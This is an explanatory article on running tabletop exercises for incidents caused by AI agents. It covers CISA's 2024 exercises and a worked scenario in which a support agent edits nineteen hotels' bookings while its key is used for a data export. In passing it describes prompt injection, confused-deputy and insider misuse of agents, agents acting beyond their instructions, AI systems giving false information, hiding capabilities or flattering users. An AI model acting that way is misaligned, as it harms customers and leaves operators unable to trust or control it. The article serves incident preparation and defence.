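# Tabletop exercises for incidents involving AI agents

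## What a tabletop exercise is and what changes when an AI agent is involved

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which the people who would respond to a real incident work through an invented one, using their actual plans but without touching live systems. Companies and public bodies use the format mostly to prepare for cyberattacks, such as ransomware or the theft of customer data. AI agents create new kinds of incidents to prepare for. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as calling tools or changing records. It can cause harm because an outsider tricked it, because an attacker took over its access, or because it pursued its task in a way that nobody asked for.

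### How an exercise runs

The usual description of a tabletop exercise comes from *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Later guides change little. An organisation that already has an incident response plan uses the exercise to check whether the plan's steps would work, whether the people named in it know their roles, and whether the plan is right about how departments depend on each other. A session lasts two to eight hours. Preparation takes at least a month, or three for a large exercise.

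Everyone with a job under the plan should take part in the exercise. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual roles: leaders who can decide to shut down a critical service, incident handlers who collect evidence and limit the damage, lawyers, press officers, human resources staff (in case an employee is the suspect) and the owners of the affected systems. CoSN's *Facilitating a Tabletop Incident Response Exercise* also includes outside vendors where relevant. They usually are relevant when an AI agent is involved, because the model often belongs to another company.

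A facilitator leads the discussion and a data collector writes down what happens. The facilitator presents the scenario, which may be only a few sentences long, and opens by asking who gets the first call and what that person may do without asking anyone. Grance and colleagues advise against long scenarios, because participants start to dissect the story and lose sight of the plan. As the exercise goes on, the facilitator releases new information in the form of injects. One sample inject from Grance and colleagues is a message that the vehicle carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will be three hours late. CoSN suggests five to ten minutes of discussion between prompts.

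In its *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) asks note-takers to record who made each decision, what triggered it, how the group reached it and who will follow it up. They may not prompt the players. Straight after the discussion, participants hold a debrief, which practitioners call a hot wash, to say what went well and where the plan fell short. The after-action report records the problems the exercise exposed, who will fix each one and by when. Many of the benefits depend on this follow-up. In ITPro's *Simulating attacks*, Dave Harvey of the consultancy KPMG warns that an exercise without it is "just a one-off event with no improvement".

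In a tabletop exercise, someone can say the team would revoke the agent's key, but nobody learns whether that would take four minutes or four hours. A drill would show this, because people carry out a real step, such as revoking a credential, against the clock. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, describes a drill as a supervised activity that checks one specific function in a single organisation. A technical attack simulation, or red-team engagement, goes further, because specialists try to break into the organisation's systems. CISA also runs these, and *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) reports on two of them. People use these terms loosely. Chris Taylor of the security firm NormCyber, for example, told ITPro that unannounced live simulations are a second style of tabletop exercise.

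The plan under discussion usually follows the ordinary stages of incident response. An organisation prepares, detects and analyses an incident, contains it (stops it from spreading or doing further harm), removes the cause, restores its systems, and then reviews what happened. Nelson and colleagues rearranged these stages in NIST's 2025 guidance, reasoning that incidents now come often and recovery can take weeks or months rather than the day or two it once took. The work itself is much the same, and responders still have to work out who or what caused the incident (attribution) while they are trying to stop it.

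### Where an agent's powers come from

A shop might use an agent to answer support tickets. The agent reads each ticket, looks up the order, writes a reply and, for small sums, issues a refund. The language model at its centre only takes in and produces text, so it can't do any of this alone. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six security agencies from five countries, lists what surrounds the model: tools, outside data sources, a memory, and privileges to act on other systems.

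When an AI agent handles a refund, the surrounding software gives the model the shop's instructions, the customer's ticket and a list of available tools. The model produces a line in a set format that amounts to "refund order 1182, $30". The software recognises the line as a tool call and sends a request to the payment system with a service credential, a key or token that lets software log in. The payment system checks that the credential is valid and permits refunds. It has no access to the ticket, so it cannot check whether the refund makes sense. It pays, records in its log that the account "support-agent" refunded order 1182, and returns a confirmation, which the software adds to the model's input.

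The permissions belong to the credential, so anyone who holds the credential or can steer the model can do everything the credential allows. A customer may be able to steer the model just by submitting a support ticket, because the shop's instructions and the customer's message both reach the model as text, and the customer can write a sentence that looks like an instruction. If the agent follows that sentence, the customer has carried out a prompt injection.

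The payment log alone will not show any of this. *When the Playbook Breaks*, by Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues at Deloitte Italy (2026), recommends that the operator (the organisation that runs the agent and sets its task and permissions) keep at least the prompts, outputs, tool calls, document search queries, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. These records contain a lot of customers' personal data, so privacy rules limit how long a shop can keep them.

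### Intent, identity and control

Incident response grew up around human attackers, and it leans on three assumptions:

- Intent: harmful acts have an author who wanted them.
- Identity: the account in the log names the actor.
- Control: disabling that account or machine ends the activity.

None of these was ever quite true, but they held often enough for people to build procedures on them.

Assuming intent helps investigators predict what an attacker will do. If a thief wants card numbers, investigators know to check the card database and look for how the data could be taken out. The legal definition of an incident that Nelson and colleagues use requires no culprit (a violation of an acceptable use policy is enough), yet all seven of their examples have an attacker. The assumption has never fitted accidents well. A clean-up script with a wrong path can delete a folder that nobody meant to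 delete, but an engineer can at least find the faulty line and the person who wrote it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a harder case, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they cause restarts, even though nobody wanted that outcome and there may be no faulty line to find.

An account used to identify a person fairly well, because only one employee had it and knew the password. Even when a thief used the account, its owner could tell investigators which actions were not theirs. Shared administrator accounts and stolen passwords weakened that link long ago. In *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), GAO, the US Congress's audit office, cites an attacker who got into several devices in February 2026 with credentials stolen in past incidents.

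Agents make such exceptions common. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, 68% of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's (*More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, 2026). Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 43% run agents under a shared service account, 31% let them operate under a human user's identity, and 36% give an agent a dedicated identity (many organisations do several of these). Aembit, which published the full report, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), commissioned the survey and sells access controls for software, so the 68% figure deserves some caution. The breakdown is probably more reliable, since it concerns how accounts work rather than how confident respondents feel.

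A dedicated identity solves only part of the problem, because the log then shows that the support agent made the refund but not who or what directed it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an example of what security engineers call a confused deputy. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the workflow of a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, and uses it to make the agent change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the trusted agent did carry out the actions.

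A human intruder usually controls an attack by typing commands through a session, and the commands stop if the team closes the account or isolates the machine. Meghnagi and colleagues describe this as the traditional meaning of containment. Even before AI agents, it sometimes failed because an intruder had planted a second way in, an insider knew a colleague's password, or a scheduled script kept running long after its author had left the company.

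Containment can fail in more ways when an agent is involved. Some agents create sub-agents to do parts of a job, and stopping the parent may not stop them. If five agents share one service credential, revoking it to stop one also cuts off the four that are working properly. If the team stops the agent's software but doesn't revoke the credential, a thief who has copied it can keep using it. Fully shutting down a customer-facing assistant may be the safest choice, but it may also be expensive. Meghnagi and colleagues therefore recommend graduated containment, in which the team can cut an agent off from one connected system within minutes. The shop could stop the agent from issuing refunds but let it keep sending replies.

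### Five explanations for the same log

Suppose the shop's payment log shows sixty refunds overnight, all from the support agent's account, to customers who had not asked for one. At least five explanations fit, and official guidance is only beginning to distinguish them. At a NIST workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon (*AI Incident Management*, 2026) proposed two classes of incident, attacks on an AI system and harm from its misuse or malfunction, and asked whether the existing guidance was sufficient. NIST's November notice, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies now use), still lists an update of the incident response guidelines as future work. Meghnagi and colleagues define an AI security incident as a compromise through AI-specific attack methods. That definition does not clearly cover harm an agent causes without an attacker.

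The most ordinary explanation is faulty software or permissions. A bug in the code around the model might swap order numbers, so that the model's output has a refund for order 1182 and the payment log has one for order 1128. A software release the day before would add to the suspicion, and engineers should be able to reproduce the fault by feeding the same output through the code without the model. A permissions fault, such as a missing cap on refunds, explains how the damage could reach sixty customers but not why the refunds began, and a team that finds it may stop looking too early.

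To find out whether prompt injection was the cause, investigators look for text addressed to the agent in a ticket, attachment or web page that it read shortly before the first wrong refund. They also check who benefited. If a dozen of the refunds went to one newly added card, somebody probably planned it. Running the suspicious ticket through the agent again is a poor test, because a harmless second run doesn't rule the ticket out as the cause. Meghnagi and colleagues point out that the same malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next, so investigators have to reconstruct events from the logs.

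If a thief used a stolen credential, the payment log contains refunds that the agent's own log lacks, because the thief called the payment system directly. The requests may also come from an unfamiliar network address or have a form that the shop's software never produces. Credential theft is more likely when keys stay the same for years or several agents share them. It is probably the easiest of the five to confirm, provided the shop kept both logs and the thief could not alter them.

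A malicious insider may be authorized to instruct the agent, in which case the technical record looks innocent. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. At the shop, the evidence would be a request through a staff channel, or an edit to the agent's standing instructions a few days earlier, under an employee's name. The team can't tell from the log whether that employee meant harm, because a careless manager who wrote "refund anyone who seems unhappy" leaves the same trace as a dishonest one. To tell them apart, the team needs to know who gained, whether anyone tried to hide the change, and what the manager says when asked.

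The remaining possibility is an uninstructed action, one that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. (*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, bases its definition of a "control incident" on the same test and counts prompt injection as an instruction.) Suppose the shop had told the agent to reduce the number of open tickets. In its outputs that evening, the agent observes that customers who get a refund rarely write again, then plans to pay people before they complain. Outputs that lead step by step from the assigned task to the harm are the best positive evidence of an uninstructed action. The tool calls should also match the payments one for one, and nothing in the instructions, tickets or retrieved documents should have asked for the refunds.

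Checking that last condition means showing that something is absent, which requires a complete record. If the shop deletes attachments after a day, an action caused by an injection in an attachment may look uninstructed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that some AI systems have provided false information or hidden their capabilities, so the agent's own explanation cannot substitute for the missing record.

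The explanations can also combine. The same agencies describe a hypothetical case in which a small coordination fault leads several agents to accept each other's errors as true, until one of them selects a malicious tool that feeds harmful instructions back into the system. This incident begins as a software fault and becomes a prompt injection. The shop also has to act before it knows the full cause. Replacing the keys stops a thief but not a poisoned ticket, while closing the ticket inbox blocks the ticket but leaves the thief with access. Restarting the agent may erase the memory that would have shown which one was responsible.

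## The first US government exercises with AI companies in 2024

On 13 June 2024 the US government held its first joint exercise with companies on an AI security incident. The scenario involved an outside attacker. CISA ran the exercise through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with companies and other governments for planning against cyberattacks. More than 50 AI experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. CISA named thirteen companies among the participants, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, along with the FBI, the NSA and the departments of Defense and Justice. Cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed, according to CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*.

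CISA was preparing a playbook for handling AI security incidents jointly with companies, and it first had to decide what counted as an incident. Clayton Romans, JCDC's associate director, told CyberScoop that an incident could endanger an AI system or another system that an AI had created. Romans also wanted AI companies new to this work to agree on a vocabulary with the security firms JCDC already knew.

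In both halves of that definition, the threat is to the AI system or something it made. The overnight refunds at the shop fit this badly. If the support agent paid them without being told to, nobody broke into the agent or the payment system, and the agent created neither the payment system nor the accounts it drew on. Romans was speaking to a reporter, so the exact wording shouldn't carry too much weight, but the scenario was built along the same lines.

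### Spam-A-Less

CISA did not disclose the scenario at the time, which Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* describes as standard practice, but it later posted the document online. In the scenario, an organisation filters its email with an AI agent called Spam-A-Less. According to Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024), the organisation had customised the agent in-house, and hackers found a way around it.

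An attacker could get around such a filter in several ways. They might write a message that the model misjudges as harmless. If the filter learns from employees' spam reports, they might feed it misleading examples over some weeks. If the filter uses a language model to read messages, they might try a prompt injection. Each of these needs a different fix, and the in-house customisation makes the cause harder to find. The organisation may have weakened the model while adapting it, in which case the problem is its own. If the weakness was already in the supplier's model, other customers probably have it too and would want to know quickly.

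The exercise had three modules. CISA brought in some of the government participants only for the third, so the companies had to explain to them an incident already under way. The purposes of the exercise, according to *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, included examining how companies respond to an AI incident with several stages and finding out when they could usefully share information about it.

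During the first two modules, the companies had to work out what had gone wrong with the filter, what to do about it, and whether to warn anyone else. When the remaining officials arrived, the companies had to decide what to tell them and what to ask for. The officials had to judge what they could do with a partial account from people they might never have met.

Of the three assumptions of ordinary incident response, the scenario did not challenge the one about intent, because hackers were involved from the start. If a participant had suggested that the filter might have failed without an attacker, later events in the scenario would soon have proved them wrong.

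It tested the question of identity slightly more. When Spam-A-Less delivers a malicious message, investigators have to trace the filter's decision back to the message or the training examples that influenced it. But the filter only failed as a defence, and the hackers still had to do the damage themselves, so nobody had to determine whether the agent itself had made a payment or changed a record.

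The exercise tested control better than the other two. A team would have to weigh stopping Spam-A-Less's bad decisions against losing the organisation's filter in the middle of an attack, and the messages it had already let through would still be in people's inboxes. However, security teams faced much the same choice with older spam filters, and an agent that only sorts mail has no sub-agents that could keep working after it is switched off.

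### A second exercise, in San Francisco

Later in 2024, CISA held a second exercise at the headquarters of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and testing for AI models. Scale AI said more than 90 experts from government and industry attended. CISA had a draft of the playbook by then and used the session to test it.

CISA also added critical infrastructure firms that were putting AI into their own operations to the second exercise. This was a sensible correction, since the companies in Reston mostly built AI, hosted it or sold security products. A power company that runs somebody else's model has different problems. It may not have the logs, and it may not be able to turn the system off without interrupting a service. CISA has posted only the first scenario, so it is hard to know from outside whether the second raised any of these problems.

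Testing the draft before publication left time to change it. Washington Technology had reported in June that the second exercise would come after the release.

### What participants took from the exercises

CISA has said much more about its objectives than about what went wrong during the exercises, and it has not posted an after-action report with the scenario. The most concrete result an official described was modest. Romans told Axios that the first exercise helped CISA learn whom to contact at the companies during an AI incident, and helped the companies learn whom to contact in the government. In a real incident, a team can lose hours looking for the right person at a model supplier. A list of names would shorten that search even if the exercise scenario were poor.

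The companies praised the exercise publicly, mostly in general terms. Many of their statements appeared in CISA's own press release, and four of the thirteen named companies (Cranium, HiddenLayer, Protect AI and Robust Intelligence) sold security for AI systems, so their praise is weak evidence that the exercise worked. Kyle Wilhoit of the security firm Palo Alto Networks told Axios that participants discussed current threats and speculated about future ones.

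A participant from Cisco gave a more detailed account, stressing quick and secure ways to exchange information, trust between companies and government, and regular repetition of the exercise. The participant also singled out the AI supply chain, because attackers increasingly target the open-source models and software libraries that many companies build on. This last point is the most useful for an operator. If the flaw is in a shared library, the organisation that notices the incident may be unable to fix the flaw, and the people who can fix it may not know about the incident.

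Joseph Lucas, another participant, was more critical. In *Thoughts*, Lucas praises how CISA ran the exercise and wants more like it, but objects to the question it set out to answer, arguing that "information sharing" is too broad a problem for anyone to solve. Lucas says the organisers should first have asked what each party lacks and what would make another party willing to supply it. Companies may already have plenty of channels but stay quiet because sharing seems riskier.

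In the Spam-A-Less example, the organisation wants to know whether other customers have seen the same attack. Its supplier knows, but could lose sales by admitting it. A security vendor would like the malicious message in order to improve its product, and a competitor may be part of the same discussion. Lucas points out that the Justice Department and the Defense Department also have very different missions, powers and data, and that public agencies sometimes struggle to share even with each other. A company might be happy to share information with one department that it would rather keep from the other. Lucas therefore suggests more specific rules on who receives what information and which details are removed, while conceding that CISA had to start somewhere.

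Sam Kinch, a former Homeland Security and Cyber Command official now at the security company Tanium, writes in CyberScoop's *CISA’s AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration* that many firms were afraid to give federal agencies details of incidents after the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline company. They feared that doing so would bring regulatory trouble or expose their data. Kinch also writes that threat reports sent to the Department of Homeland Security have often taken weeks or months to reach other federal agencies. A company that expects such a delay has little reason to risk reporting.

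Lucas's other main objection was to treating AI incidents as a separate class. Lucas argued that AI is a technique that hospitals, banks and security teams will all use, and that their existing procedures are robust enough to handle it, including the faster pace. In Lucas's view, security teams should assume that intruders will get in, and should work on detecting and containing them sooner. Other participants disagreed, telling Axios that an attack on an AI system needs a different playbook from a typical hack.

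Lucas was probably right about the incident in the exercise. A bypassed email filter is an old problem, and a competent team would know most of the steps for handling it. The argument is weaker for an agent that takes an uninstructed action. Better detection would still help, but the usual next steps, finding the intruder and removing their access, would not apply because there is no intruder. The Reston scenario could not settle the disagreement because it included no event for which the two sides would have expected different outcomes.

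### The playbook and what became of it

CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, slightly after its end-of-2024 target. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, credited about 150 specialists who had taken part in the two exercises. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and what CISA may do with that information. According to Kinch, it also has a checklist running from first detection to technical analysis, and a procedure for closer coordination among agencies when an incident needs it.

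The link to the exercises is broadly clear. Companies had practised briefing officials who arrived late, and the checklist lists what they should have ready. The explanation of CISA's own actions covers something any company lawyer would ask about before releasing a log. But CISA has credited the exercises only in general terms, so outsiders cannot tell which passages the second group of participants changed, or whether they found any fault in the draft.

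Lucas's main complaint seems to have had little effect. A checklist shows companies what to send but doesn't make them willing to send it. To encourage them to share, the playbook relies on legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which have been precarious. When the law firm K&L Gates described these protections in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* in July 2026, Congress had authorised them only until 30 September that year.

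CISA promised to update the playbook regularly, but no revised edition seems to have appeared. No public account of an incident describes anyone using the playbook either. The lack of public accounts is weaker evidence that the playbook has been neglected than the lack of a revision, because companies that report an incident in confidence seldom publicize it.

An ordinary explanation for the missing revision is that the people who would have written it left. JCDC had a small federal staff and depended on contractors for work such as drafting memos and arranging meetings. When a contract with one firm lapsed in July 2025, the number of contractors from that firm fell from more than 100 to 10, a person familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive. CISA as a whole lost roughly a third of its workforce from the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI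 learned to hack* (2026), although by May 2026 it was planning to hire more than 300 people.

Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, an overview from mid-2026, still lists JCDC's AI work as part of CISA. It also describes a new Treasury-led clearinghouse that works with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and decide which patches to release first. CyberScoop reported in July that the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, was already receiving information. In November, Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) described CISA as absent from public discussion of the administration's newest AI group. A company with an AI incident to report in late 2026 therefore has a 2025 playbook that directs it to CISA and the Treasury's newer channel, which handles software flaws and was not designed for misbehaving agents.

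### What the 2024 design could not show

The format limited how much participants could learn. Four hours divided among three modules left less than 80 minutes for each after the opening and closing remarks. If all fifty people had spoken in a module, each would have had about a minute and a half. That was enough time to learn who knew whom and where they used different terms, but a team that wanted to know whether its own staff could find the right log would have needed a smaller exercise inside one organisation.

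The choice of agent matters more now than it did then. Spam-A-Less controls whether people see a message, whereas an agent like the shop's can do harm directly, and can do a lot before an official who joins late has heard the background. The third module tested whether companies could brief the government, which was reasonable for an attack that lasts for days. It did not show who may stop an agent in the first ten minutes, before anyone knows the cause.

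A small change to the plot would have tested intent as well. Suppose there are no hackers, and the organisation has told Spam-A-Less to reduce complaints about junk mail. The agent starts deleting every message from an unfamiliar sender, including invoices and job applications, and complaints fall. The companies in Reston would have had much less to put in a standard threat report, which mostly lists things that other organisations can block, such as a network address or a malicious file. The useful facts would be the model's version, the wording of the instruction and the agent's permissions, and a company may regard some of those as trade secrets. The FBI would have no suspect, and it isn't clear that legal protections written for sharing cyber threat information would cover the report.

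Perhaps nobody should have been expected to choose that plot in 2024, when few companies had given agents much authority and the participants were still agreeing on terms. CISA and the NSA have since issued voluntary guidance, in October 2026, that covers containing AI models during testing (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The 2024 playbook exercises are still useful practice for an attack on an AI system, but an organisation that reuses the Spam-A-Less scenario unchanged will rehearse with an agent that has far less power than the ones it may now be running.

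## A support agent changes nineteen customers' records: a scenario worked through

Unlike Spam-A-Less, the agent in Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026) can change customers' records directly. It belongs to Ferncliff Bookings, an invented company of thirty-five people that sells reservation software to independent hotels and hostels. One morning the staff learn that the agent has edited the bookings of nineteen customers who hadn't asked for anything. They have to decide what to shut down before they know whether a customer tricked the agent, the software failed or somebody stole its key.

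Synergetic Solutions is a consultancy that sells facilitation for such exercises. No team's results seem to be public for this scenario or for another of the firm's scenarios, in which the agents come from outside. Both scenarios show which decisions a team would face, but they don't provide evidence of how well teams make them.

### Harbor and its key

Ferncliff's agent, Harbor, reads each new support ticket, looks up the customer's data and drafts a reply. For a few routine requests, such as fixing a typo in a guest's name or extending a hold on a room, it also makes the change. All of Ferncliff's customers share one database, and each record has a tenant ID that identifies the customer it belongs to. Harbor reaches the database through an internal API, an interface that Ferncliff's programs use to send each other requests.

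Harbor's service credential dates from when the agent was a prototype, and it lets the agent read and write every tenant's records. Under company policy, such credentials expire after ninety days, but nobody put Harbor's on the list, and the agent has been in service for eight months.

The six participants are the CEO, the heads of engineering and product, the support lead, a backend engineer and the engineer who owns Harbor. There is no lawyer or security specialist, which is realistic for a company this size. It also means the people who built the weak points have to investigate them.

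### The first forty-five minutes

At 08:15 on a Wednesday, a hotel emails the support lead. Six of its reservations have new check-out dates, the edits appear in the change log under "Harbor (support assistant)", and the hotel hasn't opened a ticket in three weeks.

Ten minutes later, Harbor's owner has the agent's action log. Between 02:40 and 03:55, Harbor sent 214 write calls (requests that change a record) across 19 tenants, all under one ticket ID. A hostel that joined Ferncliff last month, and is not one of the 19 tenants, had opened that ticket at 02:38. It asked for a longer hold on its reservation and the same for "the other properties in my group".

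The two-minute gap makes the ticket the obvious trigger, but it may not be a trick. It contains no order to ignore rules or access other accounts, and a real hotel group might send the same message. The team should find out whether the hostel has any sister properties. If it has none, the sentence looks planned. If it has three, the customer made an ordinary request and Harbor applied it to nineteen unrelated customers. That would be close to an uninstructed action, since neither Ferncliff nor the customer wanted other companies' bookings changed.

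Stricter login checks wouldn't have helped in either case, because the hostel was a real customer with a real account. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents that involve agents, notes that an agent can faithfully carry out dangerous instructions from a trusted, authenticated user.

A participant might also notice that the ticket asked for longer holds, while the hotel complained about check-out dates. Extending a hold normally gives a guest more time to confirm a booking and doesn't change the dates of the stay. The mismatch may be imprecise writing in the scenario. In a real incident it would be a useful clue, because it would mean that Harbor had misread the request as well as its scope, or that it could make changes outside its short list.

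Twenty minutes after the hotel's email (T+20), the head of engineering asks whether someone used the ticket to trick Harbor. Harbor's owner thinks this is impossible, because the API call takes its tenant ID from the ticket, not the model. The backend engineer then discovers that the tenant ID is optional, and that a call without it returns results from every tenant. Somebody left this in during the prototype stage as a convenience for an admin dashboard.

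The facilitator asks whether this is enough to call the incident a bug. It's certainly a bug, and it explains how the edits could spread, but not why Harbor left out the tenant ID that night. Perhaps the code drops the ID when a ticket mentions several properties, or perhaps the owner is wrong and the model's output can affect that part of the call. An engineer could probably settle this by reading the code and comparing the 214 calls with last week's. If the API returned everyone's bookings, the team also needs to know why Harbor edited those of only nineteen customers, and what the nineteen have in common.

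At T+30, four more hotels report changed reservations, and two of them have guests arriving that day. The support lead asks whether to blame a bug. It's too early to name a cause, but someone should phone the two hotels, give them the correct dates, and explain that an automated system changed the bookings and that the company is still finding out why. None of this depends on the cause, so there's no reason to wait for the engineers.

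At T+45, the backend engineer has a new theory that a model update caused the edits. Harbor's model supplier announced a new version on Tuesday evening, hours before they happened. Harbor's owner starts preparing to return to the old version and drafting a note to customers about a vendor change. The theory is "comfortable", the word used in the facilitator's question, because the fault would be somebody else's and the fix would be ready.

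The theory is plausible. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an OpenAI update of April 2025 that made GPT-4o overly flattering. Even OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked good alone, might have combined to cause it. A supplier may therefore be unable to confirm or rule out the theory in a morning, but Ferncliff can do some of the work itself. Suppliers often announce a version before every customer is using it, so the team should first check which version answered Harbor's requests at 02:40. If it was the new one, an engineer could run the ticket through both versions many times in a test system with made-up hotels. A clear difference in how often each version edits the wrong hotels would mean that the update contributed.

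Even then, Ferncliff's note would mislead the hotels, because Ferncliff left the tenant ID optional. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes, which they group into system factors (such as the model's training or the code around it), contextual factors (such as an ambiguous request or a tool with too much access) and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding the user). Harbor's edits could easily involve all three. A new model version might interpret "my group" too broadly in an ambiguous ticket, and the API might then accept a call it should have rejected.

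### The export at 01:10

An hour into the exercise, the head of engineering asks for the API's access log instead of Harbor's action log. The access log has an entry from 01:10, 88 minutes before the ticket existed. Someone used Harbor's credential from an address outside Harbor's network range and called a bulk export function that Harbor had never called. The API returned guest records for every tenant.

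As with the shop's stolen credential, Harbor's action log could not have shown that anyone had taken the guest records, because someone with a copy of the key can call the API without going through the software that writes the log. A team could check the log, find it accurate and complete, and still not know about the theft.

The time, the address, the unfamiliar function and the missing line in the action log all suggest that Harbor made the edits that night and that someone or something else used Harbor's identity to make the export. The evidence doesn't show whether the same person was behind both. Whoever took the records may also have opened the ticket so that the staff would spend the morning on Harbor, and in the scenario they do spend an hour on it. But a thief who already had every guest's details had good reason to avoid attention, and 214 wrong bookings were bound to draw complaints.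 The team could compare the address behind the ticket with the address behind the export, and check whether the hostel has ever taken a real booking.

They should also ask their colleagues whether anyone was testing something at 01:10 with a copy of Harbor's key. An engineer doing that from home would leave the same entry. That would be bad practice, but the incident would be much smaller, and asking takes five minutes.

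At T+75 Harbor's owner goes to revoke the credential and finds two with the same name. Harbor uses one. The second was created eleven days ago from the account of a contractor who stopped working for Ferncliff in the spring. The account was still open because someone had set it up for the prototype directly in the cloud console, outside the system that manages staff logins.

If the API log records only the credential's name, the team can't tell which of the two keys made the export. With a unique identifier for each key in the log, they can find out in a minute.

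It also undercuts the lesson in the scenario's title. Harbor would have made the same edits with a brand-new key, and an eleven-day-old key would have passed the ninety-day rule. Rotation would have stopped the export only if someone had copied the original key months earlier. Many teams would probably still write "fix credential rotation" at the top of their after-action report, but listing all the keys would have helped more, since a second "Harbor" would have stood out.

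The contractor is an obvious suspect, but the evidence is thin. A thief could have taken over the forgotten account. The contractor may also have innocently left a rotation script running, since some of these scripts create a new key under the old name before retiring the old key. Someone should ask the contractor whether any of their software still uses the account, which can be done without accusing anyone. It would be better if the CEO or a lawyer asked, because the engineers who forgot to close the account would look better if the contractor turned out to be guilty.

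### What each finding supports

The table compares the injects with the explanations Ferncliff's team considers. "Trick" means that the hostel worded its ticket to manipulate Harbor, and "insider" includes a former contractor.

| Finding | Trick | Bug | Model update | Stolen key | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:15: Harbor's name is on six edits at a hotel with no recent ticket | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
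| T+10: 214 edits have one ticket's ID and began two minutes after it | Supports | Supports | Neutral | Weakens | Weakens slightly |
| T+20: calls without a tenant ID reach every tenant | Supports | Supports strongly | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| T+30: four more hotels report changes | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| T+45: the supplier announced a new model version the evening before | Supports slightly | Neutral | Supports | Neutral | Neutral |
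| T+60: an unfamiliar address exported all guest records at 01:10 | Cannot explain it | Cannot explain it | Cannot explain it | Supports strongly | Supports |
| T+75: a former contractor's account made a second key eleven days ago | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Supports | Supports |

The rows describe two different events. Everything up to T+45 concerns the edits, and the last two rows concern the export. A stolen key explains the export well but the edits badly, since Harbor's own log contains all 214 edits. The optional tenant ID helps to explain the edits, but not why an unfamiliar address was using the key. A team that added up each column would probably conclude that someone stole a key, and would mistakenly drop the bug.

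The T+10 row is weaker evidence against an insider than against a thief with a copied key. Someone who had worked on the prototype might know that the tenant ID was optional and write a ticket to exploit it. In that case, the insider and the trick would be parts of the same explanation.

The assumption of intent works for the export but not for the edits. Stolen guest records are worth money, so it makes sense to ask who wanted them. It's hard to see who would benefit from moving check-out dates at nineteen unrelated hotels, and a team that insisted on a culprit could lose hours on the hostel. The two events also need different fixes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* observes that the boundary between AI and non-AI security incidents is hard to draw, and Ferncliff has one of each under the same name. The export is an ordinary credential incident that could have happened without AI.

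### The cost of waiting

Harbor made 214 edits in 75 minutes, or about 2.9 a minute. At that pace, it would make about 86 more wrong edits during another thirty minutes of discussion. Most people who saw that number would stop the agent at once.

But Harbor made its last logged edit at 03:55, more than four hours before the hotel's email. Half an hour of waiting would allow 86 more edits only if Harbor started again at once, so the expected number is lower. If the team puts the chance of that at one in ten, the wait would allow about nine edits on average. The true chance depends on why the edits stopped, which the team can't learn from any of the injects. If Harbor had run out of matching bookings, it would probably do nothing more until another customer mentioned a group. If it had hit a daily request limit, it could start again as soon as the limit reset.

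Because no new wrong edits have been found since 03:55, any fix will also look successful. If Harbor's owner goes back to the old model version at 09:00 and nobody finds a new wrong edit by 10:00, the team may conclude that the new version caused the problem, even though they would have seen the same result without the change.

The damaging delay happened overnight. Ferncliff could have set an alarm for any ticket that leads to edits at more than one tenant. If somebody had stopped Harbor ten minutes after it started, it would have made about 29 edits instead of 214, assuming its average pace.

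This arithmetic doesn't apply to the export, which took one request, and the staff can't get the exported records back. Leaving the key active for another half hour might do no further harm, or it might do a lot, because the key allows writing as well as reading and its holder could overwrite bookings at every hotel on the platform. The staff can reverse a wrong edit if the change log kept the old date and they reach the hotel before the guest does.

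### What to save and what to shut off first

Stopping Harbor could destroy some of the evidence about the edits, such as the agent's working memory and, on some systems, its local logs. Ezell and colleagues say that investigators looking for the cause of an agent incident need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools. For Harbor, this would mean the ticket, the model's full input and output (including any written reasoning), the model version, Harbor's standing instructions and the code that builds the API calls. Most of these survive a shutdown, but some of the model's reasoning may be held only by the supplier, so Ferncliff should ask the supplier early to keep those records.

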